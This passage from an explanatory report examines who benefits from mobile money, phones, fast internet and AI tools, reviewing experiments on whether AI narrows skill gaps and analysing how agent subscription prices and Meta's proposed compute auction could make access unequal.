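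Mobile money made transfers cheaper, which helped family and friends support each other through setbacks. Jack and Suri (2014), in *Risk Sharing and Transactions Costs*, found that households without mobile money cut their consumption by 7% after a setback such as an illness or a lost income, while households that used it did not have to cut back. Innovations for Poverty Action's *The Effects of Mobile Money on Household Financial Resilience in Kenya* explains that users received money from more people and from farther away.

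In *The long-run poverty and gender impacts of mobile money*, Suri and Jack compared the 2014 circumstances of households that had gained many nearby M-PESA outlets between 2008 and 2010 with those of households that had gained few. They estimated that M-PESA had lifted 194,000 households, 2% of Kenya's total, out of extreme poverty.

Households headed by women gained most from M-PESA. In these households, six additional outlets within a kilometer were associated with about 18.5% higher consumption per person and a fall of 9.2 percentage points in extreme poverty. Extreme poverty affected 43.3% of the whole sample. Suri and Jack estimate that 185,000 women moved into business or retail as their main occupation. Households headed by men gained much less, so M-PESA appears to have narrowed the gap between these two groups.

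Bateman, Duvendack and Loubere (2019), in *The Curious Case of M-Pesa's Miraculous Poverty Reduction Powers*, reject the finding. They argue that outlets open where customers are already richer, so the outlets would not explain the wealth. Suri and Jack had anticipated this objection. They used only the early outlets, because later ones were more likely to follow demand, and found that the early locations were unrelated to households' previous consumption. Bateman and colleagues' criticism of the data is stronger. Outside Nairobi, the survey lost 35% of its households over six years, and Suri and Jack dropped Nairobi itself after 2011. The poverty results held when they adjusted for the households lost outside the capital, but the figure of 194,000 is probably less certain than it sounds.

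Other objections concern effects the study did not measure. A new market stall may take its customers from the stall next to it. M-PESA's owner, Safaricom, began offering instant loans by phone, which Bateman and colleagues blame for a growing debt problem. They add that cheap transfers do little for people whose relatives are poor too. A trial in Uganda partly supports this point. According to VoxDev's *The impact of mobile money on poor rural households*, mobile money helped households that received money from others but had limited effects on the average household. In a related trial in Bangladesh, poor rural families with a relative working elsewhere were given training and help with using mobile money, and they received more money, consumed more and became less poor.

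Bateman and colleagues also see extraction from the poor in Safaricom's 2019 profit of $620 million, almost all of which went to shareholders. Suri and Jack's results suggest that users gained too. M-PESA could make poor households less vulnerable while making most of the country dependent on one company for payments. Personal agents could similarly help their users and still strengthen the provider.

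### Phones in Kerala and fast internet in Africa

Mobile phone service reached the coast of Kerala, a state in southern India, in stages between 1997 and 2001. Until then, fishermen at sea could not find out which beach markets still had buyers. Some threw away fish they could not sell while buyers a few miles along the coast went without. Phones let them call ahead. The economist Robert Jensen found in *The Digital Provide* (2007) that the waste disappeared and that prices along the coast became nearly equal. Fishermen's profits rose by about 8% on average, and consumers paid about 4% less.

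Fishermen without phones also gained, because fewer boats now crowded into the same market, but they gained less than those with phones. Even Toyama, in *Can Technology End Poverty?* (2010), calls Jensen's research rigorous, but he objects to the inference that phones will therefore end poverty. Nearly everyone wants to talk and can do it well, so in his terms the phone amplified a desire and an ability that most people already had.

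Fast internet in Africa is harder to classify. In *The Arrival of Fast Internet and Employment in Africa* (2019), Jonas Hjort and Jonas Poulsen studied 12 countries as undersea cables reached the coast, comparing places that the land network linked to the cables with places it did not. Employment rose in the connected places, including among less educated people, and the gains did not seem to come from jobs lost elsewhere. But the overall increase was in higher-skill occupations. Fast internet may have favored skilled work in Africa, as it did in Norway, while still leaving people with little schooling better off.

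Because the two cases differ, we should be careful about predicting who gains by looking only at the technology. One likely reason for the difference is that companies in Norway already employed many people in routine office and factory work, which broadband could replace. In the African countries, the new connections helped companies start up, become more productive and export, and those companies needed to hire.

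### Why some technologies helped people with less skill

The skill a technology requires explains part of the pattern. Anyone who can talk can use a phone to ask the price of fish, and sending money by text takes a few steps that a neighbor can demonstrate. Learning mathematics from a laptop with little help from a teacher is much harder. Agents are closer to the phone for simple errands, because people can tell them what they want in ordinary language. But users need more skill to decide what is worth asking for, or to notice that a confident answer about a lease is wrong, and in those cases agents are closer to the laptop. Experiments with AI can measure how much that judgment still matters.

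But skill in using the technology can't explain the losses in Norway. A warehouse clerk whose pay fell there may never have used broadband at work. The employer used it and needed less of the clerk's labor. A tool saves people time when it replaces a task they do for themselves, but lowers their income when it replaces a task they do for pay. For example, an agent that handles a tenant's paperwork helps the tenant. But a tenant who handles other people's paperwork for a living may lose more from the employer's agents than they gain from their own.

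Zuckerberg's argument is mainly about the first kind of replacement, in which the individual owns the result. The Norwegian evidence is about the second kind. Giving each clerk a personal agent would not have changed what the employer was willing to pay for routine work.

Poor people gained most clearly when a technology removed an obstacle that richer people could already get around. Kenyans with bank accounts, for example, had less need of M-PESA. Much of what agents offer is similar. Rich people already have accountants, lawyers and assistants, while everyone else spends their own time on forms and phone calls, or gives up on the refund. If agents do this work at little or no cost, people who could never afford to delegate it stand to gain the most relative to what they had. But an agent can only claim what its user is owed, just as mobile money could only help Ugandan households receive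 money if they had somebody to send it.

Agents also spare everyone effort, such as the work of applying for an apartment. M-PESA made it cheaper to send money to a parent without leaving anyone else with less, but making applications easier doesn't add apartments, so applicants still compete for the same ones.

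## Whether AI replaces the user's skill or rewards it

Studies across many kinds of work conflict on who gains most from AI. *Automation Experiments and Inequality* (Benzell and Myers, 2025) lists ten studies of people doing the same job with and without AI. AI narrowed the gap between stronger and weaker workers in seven studies and widened it in three. Most of the tools only made suggestions, which a person then had to use well, whereas an agent may finish the job itself. But the studies still help show how much a user's own judgment affects the result.

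### Where weaker users gained most

The early studies found that AI helped weaker workers catch up. Noy and Zhang (2023) had 444 college-educated professionals do a writing task, some of them with ChatGPT. Those with ChatGPT wrote better and finished sooner, and the weaker writers gained most. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond studied 5,172 customer-support agents as their company introduced an AI assistant. With the assistant, agents solved 15% more problems per hour on average. Novice and lower-skilled agents solved at least 30% more, while the rate for the most experienced agents hardly changed. The assistant may have passed on the best agents' methods to everyone else.

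In *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues (2026) summarize these results and note that people who do the same job tend to have similar education, so studies within one occupation can't show what AI does for people whose education differs widely. They therefore recruited 1,174 adults aged 25 to 45 in Argentina. The less educated group had finished high school but completed less than half of any further degree.

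Each participant received an email from an imaginary boss about a problem at a business, such as a cafeteria, with a report containing text, a chart and a table. They had to reply with a diagnosis and a solution. A randomly chosen group could use an assistant built on OpenAI's GPT-4.1. Without the assistant, better-educated participants outscored less educated ones by 0.548 standard deviations. If scores followed a bell curve, the average better-educated participant did better than about 71% of the less educated group. With the assistant, the gap was 0.139 standard deviations.

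Both groups improved a great deal. Less educated participants with the assistant scored 1.242 standard deviations higher than those without it, and far higher than better-educated participants without it. This is close to the row in the earlier table where the agent replaces Ana's and Ben's own ability. The remaining gap between the groups seems to reflect how they used the assistant, since better-educated participants wrote more detailed prompts and organized the work better.

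The assistant was also unusually easy to use because Cruces and colleagues had already loaded the boss's report into it, so nobody had to work out what information to give it. An agent with access to its user's email and accounts might have the same advantage over a chatbot that starts with no information.

Ni, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI in Action*, found a less welcome narrowing of the gap between workers at Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce company. The company randomly gave some customer-service workers an assistant that diagnosed customers' problems and suggested solutions. On average, workers became faster and got better ratings, but customers were about as likely as before to return within three days with the same problem. The workers with the lowest previous ratings improved most.

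The top fifth of workers got lower ratings with the assistant, and more of their customers came back for more help. Workers at Alibaba handle several chats at once, and the best ones spent longer away from a chat when they used the assistant, which may have disrupted a routine that already worked. So part of the gap between the best workers and the rest closed because the best service declined. Similarly, AI coding tools slowed experienced software developers by 19% in a 2025 experiment by Becker and colleagues.

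Even if AI narrows the performance gap within a job, the gap between jobs may remain. Bhatia (2023) describes an experiment with a representative sample of working-age people in the UK. ChatGPT usually reduced performance differences within occupational groups but not between them. Lichtinger argues in *AI Narrows Performance Gaps* that experiments like these leave out much of what determines inequality. For example, they give everyone the same task, although junior and senior people usually do different ones.

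### Where stronger users gained most

In Kenya, AI advice seems to have hurt struggling businesses. Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2023) recruited 640 small-business owners. Half could consult an AI adviser built on GPT-4 over WhatsApp, and the rest got ordinary business-training guides. According to the latest abstract of *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, the AI had no clear average effect on revenue and profit. But owners whose businesses had been doing poorly did nearly 10% worse with it, while those already doing well may have gained more than 15%.

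Both groups asked similar questions and got similar advice, but they acted on different parts of it. Columbia Business School explains that weaker owners more often followed generic suggestions, such as cutting prices or advertising more, which could cost them money without fixing the underlying problem. Stronger owners tended to choose advice that suited their business. David Holtz, one of the researchers, concludes that people need some expertise to benefit from AI advice.

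The two percentages come from subgroups and rely on owners' self-reports, so the difference between the groups is more certain than the size of either effect. A current model might give fewer bad suggestions than GPT-4 did, but it would still need information about the business that a struggling owner may not think to mention.

*When GenAI increases inequality* (Roldán-Monés, 2024) reports on a debating contest for 142 undergraduates in Spain in spring 2023. Everyone debated once without AI. A randomly chosen half then had 20 minutes of training in ChatGPT and used it to prepare for more one-on-one debates, on topics such as rent control. Judges who knew nothing about the experiment scored the recordings. Students on merit scholarships did 12% better with ChatGPT, while the effect on the others was 1.7%, too small to distinguish from zero.

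Stronger students improved on four of the judges' five criteria, including the credibility of their evidence and their ability to refute an opponent. Weaker students improved only in how clearly they presented their position. The sample was small, and ChatGPT was a few months old and new to most of the students, so the numbers may be a poor guide to the effects of today's models. Which criteria improved for each group is more informative, because it suggests what weaker students couldn't get from the AI.

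The evidence on software developers conflicts. In *Who is using AI to code?*, Daniotti and colleagues (2026) trained a program to recognize AI-written code and used it to track 160,097 developers on GitHub, a site where people share and work on code, until the end of 2024. American developers who had just joined the site used AI for 37% of their code, and the most experienced for 27%. Among senior developers, going from no AI to the American average of 29% came with 6.2% more commits, which are saved sets of changes to a program, but early-career developers showed no clear gain.

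Cui and colleagues found the opposite in experiments with 4,867 developers at three technology companies. Less experienced developers were more likely to adopt an AI coding assistant and gained more from it, according to MIT Sloan. These experiments are better evidence that AI caused the gains, because Daniotti and colleagues compared the same developers at different times, and something else could have changed when a developer started using more AI. But the developers in the two studies also worked under different conditions, which may explain part of the disagreement.

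### Who has to judge the result

Roldán-Monés suggests that AI helps weaker people most when they can copy its answer, and stronger people most when they can't. This fits most of the results. A participant in Argentina could paste a good reply into the email, but a debater had to understand an argument well enough to defend it against an opponent whose replies were unpredictable.

The task is only part of the explanation, though, because small-business owners in Kenya could also copy the AI's advice, and copying it hurt them. It also matters who decides whether the output is any good. Alibaba already had fairly standard procedures for refunds and exchanges, so its workers rarely had to decide what a good solution would be. In Kenya, each owner had to judge whether a lower price would bring in customers or just lose money. The debating scores also fit this explanation, since ChatGPT could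 organize a weak student's speech, but the student still had to tell good arguments from bad ones.

The same difference might explain the conflicting results for developers, though neither study tested this. A junior developer at a company usually works on tasks someone else chose, and a senior colleague reviews the code. A beginner on GitHub may have to do more of the choosing and reviewing alone.

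Benzell and Myers add another factor, which is whether people who are good at one part of a job are also good at the rest. Suppose a job has two parts, drafting and judgment, and a person's output is the square root of their drafting skill times their judgment. Ana scores 20 on each and Ben scores 80 on each, so their outputs are 20 and 80, as in the earlier table. An AI then becomes available that can draft but not judge, and each of them uses it only if it drafts better than they do. Its skill at drafting rises from one row to the next:

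| AI's drafting skill | Ana | Ben | Relative gap | Absolute gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 20 | 80 | 4 to 1 | 60 |
| 45 | 30 | 80 | 2.7 to 1 | 50 |
| 80 | 40 | 80 | 2 to 1 | 40 |
| 180 | 60 | 120 | 2 to 1 | 60 |
| 720 | 120 | 240 | 2 to 1 | 120 |

Until the AI drafts as well as Ben, only Ana has a use for it, so she catches up. After that, both of them use it, and each improvement adds more to Ben's output because he has better judgment. Benzell and Myers measure inequality by the absolute gap and find that in many cases it falls and then rises as the technology improves. In this example, the relative gap falls by half and stays there.

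The pattern can differ if people have different strengths. Suppose Ben outsells Ana because customers like him, although his paperwork is terrible. Ana does excellent paperwork but puts customers off. An AI that does paperwork helps Ben first, so it widens the gap between them from the start.

People who are good at one thinking skill tend to be good at others. Among 1,618 Americans, Benzell and Myers found a correlation of 0.61 between math and verbal scores on the SAT, a college admissions test (0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). They tentatively suggest that this is why most studies so far have found a narrowing gap between workers. AI was better than the weakest workers at the tasks studied, but not yet better than the best, as in the second row of the table. If they are right, this is a stage that AI will pass through, and the absolute gap should then start to grow again unless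 AI also gets better at judgment. In their model, equality comes fastest if AI improves at every part of the job at once.

The model assumes that people know when the AI is better than they are. Benzell and Myers acknowledge that this is sometimes false, and Kenya is an example. The struggling owners would have lost nothing if they had used the advice only when it was better than their own plans.

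### Skill in working with AI

People who are good at using AI may not be the best educated. Anand and Idan (2026), in *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide*, tested this with 179 students at Texas A&M University, most of them in engineering. The students spent at least three hours a day for three days teaching themselves how large language models work. Some could use only the free version of ChatGPT, and others could use anything except AI. On the final exam, the students with ChatGPT averaged 56% and the others 48%.

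How much students gained from ChatGPT depended on their skill in working with AI, which Anand and Idan define as writing precise prompts, checking the answers, and refining them over several rounds. Students with higher grades did not gain significantly more, and neither did those who already knew more about the subject. Beginners gained more than advanced students if they were skilled in working with AI, but much less if they weren't.

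Anand and Idan give conflicting accounts of how they measured the skill. They first list it among the things students rated themselves on in a survey before the study, but later write that they inferred it from the students' behavior rather than asking for a self-assessment. If the measure did come from the survey, it may partly reflect confidence or experience with chatbots. This problem doesn't affect the finding that grades didn't matter, but that finding comes from students at one university, whose grades and backgrounds probably differ much less than those of the general public. That result doesn't contradict the finding in Argentina that better-educated people used the assistant somewhat better.

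Anand and Idan also gave some beginners a roadmap of topics to study in a sensible order. These students averaged 45%, against 38% for beginners who had ChatGPT and no roadmap. Their scores were also less spread out, with a standard deviation of 14 percentage points against 22. The roadmap seemed to help the students with the least AI skill most. The higher average was only weakly significant, but it makes the narrower spread less likely to be simply the result of the best students doing worse. A third group of beginners studied for an extra hour a day and did no better than those who didn't.

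The roadmap probably helped because a beginner doesn't know what to ask. If so, an agent's supplier can provide some of the skill its users lack. A tenant who has never heard of a break clause doesn't need to ask about one if the agent always goes through the same list of clauses. Anand and Idan also recommend 60 to 90 minutes of training in working with AI, but they did not test it, and 20 minutes of training did little for the weaker debaters in Spain.

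### Agents that do the whole task

Most evidence on agents that carry out whole tasks comes from programming. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analyzes about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent, from October 2025 to April 2026. On average, people made about 70% of the decisions about what to do and 20% of the decisions about how to do it.

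In Anthropic's analysis, being a programmer made little difference to whether a session succeeded. In sessions that produced code, people in software jobs succeeded 34% of the time and everyone else 29%, counting only successes with firm evidence, such as a passed test. Understanding the task mattered more. An accountant who has never programmed counts as an expert if they know exactly which rules a script must enforce and notice when it breaks one. Novices succeeded in 15% of their sessions, and people with intermediate or greater expertise in 28% to 33%. Novices were also much more likely to give up when something went wrong.

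If we count partial success, however, the gap looks much smaller, with success rates of 77% for novices and 91% to 92% for people with at least intermediate expertise. Most of the benefit of expertise came from moving from novice to intermediate. This is encouraging for personal agents, because most people have a working knowledge of their own errands, though far fewer understand leases or taxes that well.

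An AI model read each session and rated the user's expertise, based partly on whether the user corrected Claude or Claude corrected the user. A session that went smoothly could therefore have made its user look more expert. Anthropic compared sessions of the same kind, in the same month and of similar value, but this would not remove the problem. Schulz reports a similar pattern in *The productivity impact of coding agents*, written for the company behind the coding tool Cursor and based on a University of Chicago economist's study of Cursor users. Experienced developers planned more before coding and seemed to be better at working with agents.

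*Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026) reports that experts tended to break a task into parts, steer the AI through them and review the results critically, while novices tended to paste in the task and accept what came back. One senior designer, working outside their own field, sent only two prompts in the session. The first contained the entire assignment. The second asked the AI whether its prototype met all the requirements, and this was the only check on the prototype. The designer considered the work human-led, but the researchers classified it as AI-led.

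Agents have also made human review scarcer relative to the work that needs it. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) tracked more than 100,000 developers as they adopted three generations of AI tools, comparing them with similar developers a year earlier. After adopting all three, including agents that work on their own, developers made 180% more commits but released only 30% more software, because people still had to review the code and prepare it for release. The effects on coding were larger for less active developers, which suggests that the gap between developers narrowed somewhat, although less active developers aren't necessarily less skilled.

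Demirer and colleagues use these numbers to estimate how easily AI output can replace human effort. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, which is 1 in the table of Ana's and Ben's drafting. They estimate it at 0.25 for software, which means that more AI output is of little use without more human effort. With that elasticity, a person with drafting skill *d* and judgment *j* would produce ((*d*^(−3) + *j*^(−3))/2)^(−1/3). This can never exceed about 1.26 times *j*, however good the drafting gets. Even an AI that drafted infinitely well would raise Ana's output only from 20 to about 25 and Ben's from 80 to about 101, so the relative gap would return to 4 to 1.

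This example applies an estimate about software production to two imaginary people, so the exact numbers don't matter much. But it shows how an agent could do nearly all the work and still leave the gap between its users as large as before, if the part left to them limits the result.

So far, agents seem to have removed much of the need for skill in carrying out a task, but users still need skill to choose what to do and check the result. Better agents will probably take over some of the choosing and checking too, and this should be easiest where the user can readily see whether the agent succeeded. A novice can see whether a refund has arrived, and so can judge an agent that requests refunds about as well as an expert can. But a mistake in a lease may go unnoticed for years. An agent that almost never made such mistakes would still protect the novice, but the novice would have to trust that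 it was reliable.

A second agent could check the work of the first, and the user would then need judgment mainly when the two disagreed. Agents can also suggest goals, as Muse does. Some of the remaining choices, such as whether to live near work or near family, depend on preference and require no expertise. Anthropic writes that if expertise comes to matter less over time, this would suggest models are starting to supply the judgment themselves. Its seven months of data can't settle the question. Over that period, the success gap between people in software jobs and everyone else stayed the same, while both groups succeeded more often.

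### Learning to work without the AI

Checking an agent's work requires some of the skill that the agent replaces, and people may not develop that skill if they never do the work themselves. Cruces and colleagues looked for signs of this in Argentina. Immediately after the main task, they took away the assistant and asked everyone to explain the problem's root cause and answer two questions about the report.

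People who had used the assistant did no worse than those who had worked alone, and the less educated users did slightly better, by 0.171 standard deviations. But less educated users scored 0.200 standard deviations below better-educated users, so part of the education gap returned. The 0.200 comes from a different and much shorter test than the 0.139 on the main task, so the two aren't strictly comparable.

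People's own effort seemed to matter a lot. Those who relied heavily on the assistant did well on the main task with or without much effort, but they did much better on the questions afterwards only if they had stayed engaged. However, people chose how much effort to make, and those who tried harder may have been different to begin with.

In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026) had 124 American graduates solve logic puzzles by putting six objects in the right order. In the middle stage, some participants could buy hints that each revealed one object's position. Everybody then solved more puzzles without help. People with no access to hints placed 1.95 more objects correctly per minute in the last stage than in the first, while people with cheap hints placed 1.32 more, a difference that was only weakly significant. As in Argentina, people who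 spent more of their time reasoning on their own gained more skill. Once Wu and colleagues accounted for this, how often people asked for hints didn't seem to matter.

The hints were always correct but explained nothing, so they were more like an answer key than a tutor. In other recent work that Wu and colleagues review, Liu and colleagues found that AI help with mathematics and reading made people less persistent and worse at working alone afterwards. Shen and Tamkin found that AI help could weaken programmers' understanding of code, although some ways of using it preserved learning.

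This matters little for errands that people are happy never to learn. Few people would be worse off for forgetting how to request a refund, as long as they still had the agent. It matters more for people who will later have to judge the work. New developers on GitHub hand more of their code to AI than experienced developers do, so they miss some of the practice that would have taught them to spot mistakes in it.

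## What more money buys

In most of these experiments, everyone who got AI got the same AI. Outside an experiment, the AI people get depends on what they pay, so Ben could get better results than Ana by paying more, even if his judgment is no better than hers.

### How two agents can differ

Money can buy a better model, more time on each problem, more agents at once and access to more services.

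According to a price comparison by the AI company Lindy, ChatGPT's free and $8 plans run on small models called Luna, while the $20 plan adds the much larger GPT-6 Astra. The Decoder reports that Meta's $7.99 and $19.99 monthly plans buy more compute and longer reasoning in the Meta AI app, which is separate from the Muse agent. Running more agents also takes more equipment. Each of OpenAI's dots has its own computer in the cloud (Forlini, 2026, *Musk says Grok Bot's costs are 'unsustainably high'*).

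Some abilities come only with a paid plan. Muse can phone insurers, cable companies and other American businesses, but only for people who pay at least $20 a month (Keverenge, 2026, *Meta brings Pixel-like Call for Me features to Muse for $20/month*). Free users still have to make these calls and wait on hold themselves.

Paying for an ability doesn't guarantee that it works, because the people and businesses an agent contacts can refuse to deal with it. *What Muse's paid-only AI phone calls mean for you* (Owen, 2026) reports that many businesses hang up on AI callers. Resy, a restaurant-booking service, has said it will delete the accounts of people who use automated agents, according to *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (Axios, 2026). People with human assistants can still have them book tables.

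### Prices and limits

These were the main consumer plans in late 2026:

| Plan | Monthly price | Personal agent? | What it includes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muse, free | $0 | Yes | 100 million tokens a week |
| Muse, middle plan | $20 | Yes | 500 million tokens a week, phone calls |
| Muse, top plan | $100 | Yes | 3 billion tokens a week, phone calls |
| ChatGPT Free | $0 | No | Small models |
| ChatGPT Go | $8 | No | Small models, more messages and uploads |
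| ChatGPT Plus | $20 | Yes | Larger models |
| ChatGPT Pro | $100, $200 or $500 | Yes | Higher limits; the fastest models at $500 only |

Tokens are the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. The figure for Muse's free allowance comes from a Zuckerberg post cited in Gizmodo's *Meta’s Muse Let Me Waste a Mind-Boggling Amount of Free Compute*, and the figures for the paid plans come from Owen. The free allowance of 100 million tokens is far more than anyone could read in a week, but an agent may reread its instructions and earlier work at every step. If it reread 50,000 tokens each time and Meta counted them all, the free allowance would cover about 2,000 steps, and the $100 plan would cover 60,000.

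ChatGPT's limits are harder to compare because they depend on the model. In September, OpenAI estimated that a subscriber to the $20 Plus plan could send about 5 to 45 messages every five hours to GPT-6 Astra, or about 250 to 2,000 to the smaller GPT-5.6 Luna, according to *돈 냈는데 '사용 한도 초과?'* (최, 2026), an article on the South Korean news site iNews24. The plan therefore allowed roughly 45 to 50 times as many messages with the weaker model. Subscribers who reach a limit can wait, switch to a cheaper model, upgrade their plan or buy extra credits.

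Companies change these limits often. On 29 September, OpenAI introduced the $500 plan and announced that it would halve usage on the $200 plan, according to *‘A new renaissance of creativity’* (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI has since doubled the allowance for Work and Codex, its tools for longer tasks and coding, on the $100 and $500 plans, but left the $20 plan unchanged. This doubled the ratio between the $100 and $20 allowances. After OpenAI corrected a billing mistake in November, paying users began to reach their limits up to 40% faster at the same price, according to *ChatGPT's GPT-6.2 honeymoon is over* (Barlow, 2026).

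How much these prices matter depends on income. The next table uses round figures for annual economic output per person, $90,000 in the United States and $3,000 in India. It also includes an American household with an income of $25,000 a year, the upper limit of the lowest income group in the Census survey of AI use.

| Monthly price | Average American | US household on $25,000 | Average Indian |
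|---|---|---|---|
| $8 | 0.1% of income | 0.4% | 3.2% |
| $20 | 0.3% | 1.0% | 8% |
| $100 | 1.3% | 4.8% | 40% |
| $500 | 6.7% | 24% | 200% |

In the United States, $20 a month is a small expense for most people. In India it is a large one, and most Indians earn less than the national average. Companies could charge less in poorer countries, as OpenAI already does for its $8 plan in some markets, but Meta may not. Free Press Journal's *Meta Muse India Pricing Tipped* reports expected Indian prices for Muse of 1,799 and 8,999 rupees a month, close to the American prices. Meta hadn't confirmed them, and Indians were still on a waiting list.

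Subscribers may be getting more than they pay for. *Anthropic Subscriptions Offer 5x+ More Value Than OpenAI* (Megalaa, Kan and Patel, 2026) describes subscriptions as heavily subsidized and estimates that at Anthropic they bring in only 10% of revenue but can use over 40% of the compute that runs its models. Businesses that pay by the token get much less compute for each dollar, so for now the subsidy helps individuals relative to institutions. But it may not last. Elon Musk said that the cost of running Grok Bot, a rival agent from SpaceX, was "unsustainably high relative to revenue", and users began to reach their limits sooner.

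### Why more compute usually gives better results

A model produces its output one token at a time, and each token takes computation, so an agent that uses ten times as many tokens on a problem costs roughly ten times as much to run. The agent can use the extra tokens to compare several plans, test its answer and go back when something fails. Running ten agents that each try the whole problem also costs about ten times as much as running one.

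Repeated attempts help because only one of them has to succeed. If each attempt has a probability *p* of success, and the attempts are independent, the probability that at least one of *n* succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. For an easy, a medium and a hard task, this gives:

| Attempts (and relative cost) | Easy task | Medium task | Hard task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 30% | 2% |
| 4 | 99.99% | 76% | 8% |
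| 16 | Almost 100% | 99.7% | 28% |
| 64 | Almost 100% | Almost 100% | 73% |

On the easy task, four attempts are almost always enough, and another sixty add almost nothing. On the hard task, someone who can afford 64 attempts will probably succeed, while someone who can afford only one will almost certainly fail. This fits the research that Sharp and colleagues cite, in which adding agents helped more on harder tasks.

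The table overstates the benefit in practice. Agents built on the same model tend to make the same mistakes, so their attempts aren't independent. Someone also has to recognize the successful attempt. An automatic test can often do this for computer code, but for business advice the owner would have to choose among 64 plans and might choose a bad one. OpenAI tells subscribers that a larger allowance "does not guarantee twice as many completed tasks".

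A better model also costs more, and the price can rise much faster than the quality. Suppose a small model completes 60 out of 100 varied tasks, and a large one completes 80 but costs 50 times as much per task. The Plus allowance went about 50 times as far with Luna as with GPT-6 Astra.

A 50-fold increase in cost is about 5.6 doublings, so each doubling in this example adds about 3.5 tasks on average. A person on a small budget gets three-quarters of the large model's results for 2% of the money.

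But the extra 20 tasks may be the ones that matter most. The small model could cancel a subscription just as well but fail at a difficult research problem.

A company can get more than even ChatGPT's $500 plan offers by paying by the token for as many agents as it can afford. AI developers can also use models they haven't released to anyone.

### Meta's proposed auction

Meta sells Muse in fixed plans, but Zuckerberg's essay proposes selling extra compute through a "dynamic auction mechanism". He says it would give everyone the lowest possible price and direct capacity to "whatever people collectively find most valuable". Meta has given no rules for the auction, but a simple example shows what "valuable" would mean.

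Suppose Meta auctions enough compute to run a strong agent for a week. It uses a common type of auction in which the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. Ana earns $25,000 a year and wants the agent to appeal a rejected insurance claim. She would spend 4% of a year's income on it, so she bids $1,000. Ben earns $250,000 and wants help redesigning his kitchen. He would spend only 1% of his income, so he bids $2,500. Ben gets the compute for $1,000, which is 0.4% of his income.

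Ana was willing to spend four times as large a share of her income as Ben was, but he still outbid her because he earns ten times as much. To win, she would have had to offer more than ten times the share of income that he did.

The same result follows if an extra dollar matters less to people who already have more. Suppose each doubling of income adds the same amount to a person's well-being, so well-being is the logarithm of income, *y*. If the agent adds *b* to well-being, the most the person would pay, *w*, satisfies ln(*y*) − ln(*y* − *w*) = *b*. This gives *w* = *y*(1 − *e*^(−*b*)), so two people who would benefit equally bid in proportion to their incomes. Ana might have to bid even less if she had no savings and couldn't borrow against the money she hoped to recover.

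*The Future is for Everyone Meta*, a blog post criticizing Zuckerberg's essay, makes the same objection. It argues that auctions give resources to whoever pays the clearing price, the price at which demand matches supply, and that employers have far more capital to bid with than workers do. This would matter most if the bidders were opponents. For example, if Ben ran the insurance company, he could outbid Ana for the compute she needed to argue against him.

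The post also argues that if intelligence is scarce enough to auction, rich people will get more of it, and if it becomes abundant, there will be nothing left to auction. But compute could be scarce at noon and plentiful at three in the morning. Ana's appeal could probably wait until the price fell overnight, whereas on a fixed monthly plan she would pay the same at any hour.

There are other good reasons to hold an auction. As Zuckerberg points out, the amount of compute is finite, so any system will leave some requests unmet. Under a fixed limit, an urgent appeal gets no more priority than an idle experiment. *Gizmodo*'s reporter used an enormous amount of free compute on "Nothing in Particular", which even a low price would have discouraged. An auction would let someone buy a great deal of compute for one difficult week without paying for a large plan all year. The revenue could help pay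 for the free version and for more data centers. Some high bidders would be doing work that benefits many people, such as developing a drug.

If Ana were given the compute and were free to sell it, Ben might offer her $1,500. She valued it at about $1,000, so she would probably accept, and both would be better off. Ben would get the compute, as he did in the auction, but Ana would be paid instead of Meta. The auction may therefore be a reasonable way to decide who uses compute. The inequality comes from the bidders' incomes and from who owned the compute to begin with.

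An auction could still make agents more unequal than fixed plans do. Muse's top plan offers 30 times as many tokens as the free one, however rich the subscriber is. In an auction without a cap, a rich bidder could buy thousands of times as many. Meta could limit how much each person may buy, or reserve a large part of its capacity for free users and auction the rest. The amount reserved would probably matter more to people with little money than the auction's rules.

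### When a cheaper agent is good enough

Defenders of Zuckerberg's plan can reply that this matters little if prices keep falling and the free agent can already do what most people need. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, told Axios that the "vast majority of users" should be able to manage within Muse's free tier. Wang has a product to promote, but the *Gizmodo* reporter struggled to find uses for the free allowance, which supports his claim, at least for present-day errands.

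The price of a given ability has been falling. Dots moved from the $100 plan to the $20 plan in about two months. OpenAI made this possible partly by sending easier tasks to cheaper models, and it says its newer GPT-6.2 Sol costs about a seventh as much as GPT-6 Astra on harder everyday tasks, according to Forlini. Competition also lowers prices. *Meta Sparks A Price War* reports that in July Meta offered a model for a fraction of the $25 to $50 per million output tokens that its near rivals charged.

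However, the price of the best agent hasn't fallen in the same way. Early in 2026, OpenAI's most expensive consumer plan cost $200 a month, ten times the price of Plus. It now costs $500, 25 times the price of Plus. Agents also use more compute as they become more capable and run all day, which can offset some of the savings from cheaper tokens.

Falling prices help most with tasks that have a fixed goal, such as getting the $300 television refund. If a free agent gets the refund 90% of the time and a premium one 99% of the time, they recover $270 and $297 on average. With a difference of $27 per refund, a plan that cost $100 more each month would pay for itself only if its user had about four such refunds to claim every month. Once the free agent also reaches 99%, the premium agent can recover at most $3 more per refund on average, however much stronger it gets.

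In many everyday tasks, the user can tell when the agent has finished, and one person's success doesn't reduce anyone else's chances. Examples include renewing a license, comparing electricity tariffs, translating a letter from a school and claiming a benefit that goes to everyone who qualifies. A good free agent could help poor people get results close to those of rich people on these tasks, even if the rich had far more compute.

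In a positional contest, where the result depends on doing better than someone else, an agent that was good enough last year may no longer be enough. Economists often model such contests by assuming that each side's chance of winning equals its share of the total effort. Suppose Ana spends $20 on compute for a lawsuit and Ben spends $100. His chance of winning is 100/(20 + 100), or 83%. If compute becomes ten times cheaper, each gets ten times as much for the same money, and his chance is still 83%. Lower prices would help Ana only if she could increase her spending relative to his.

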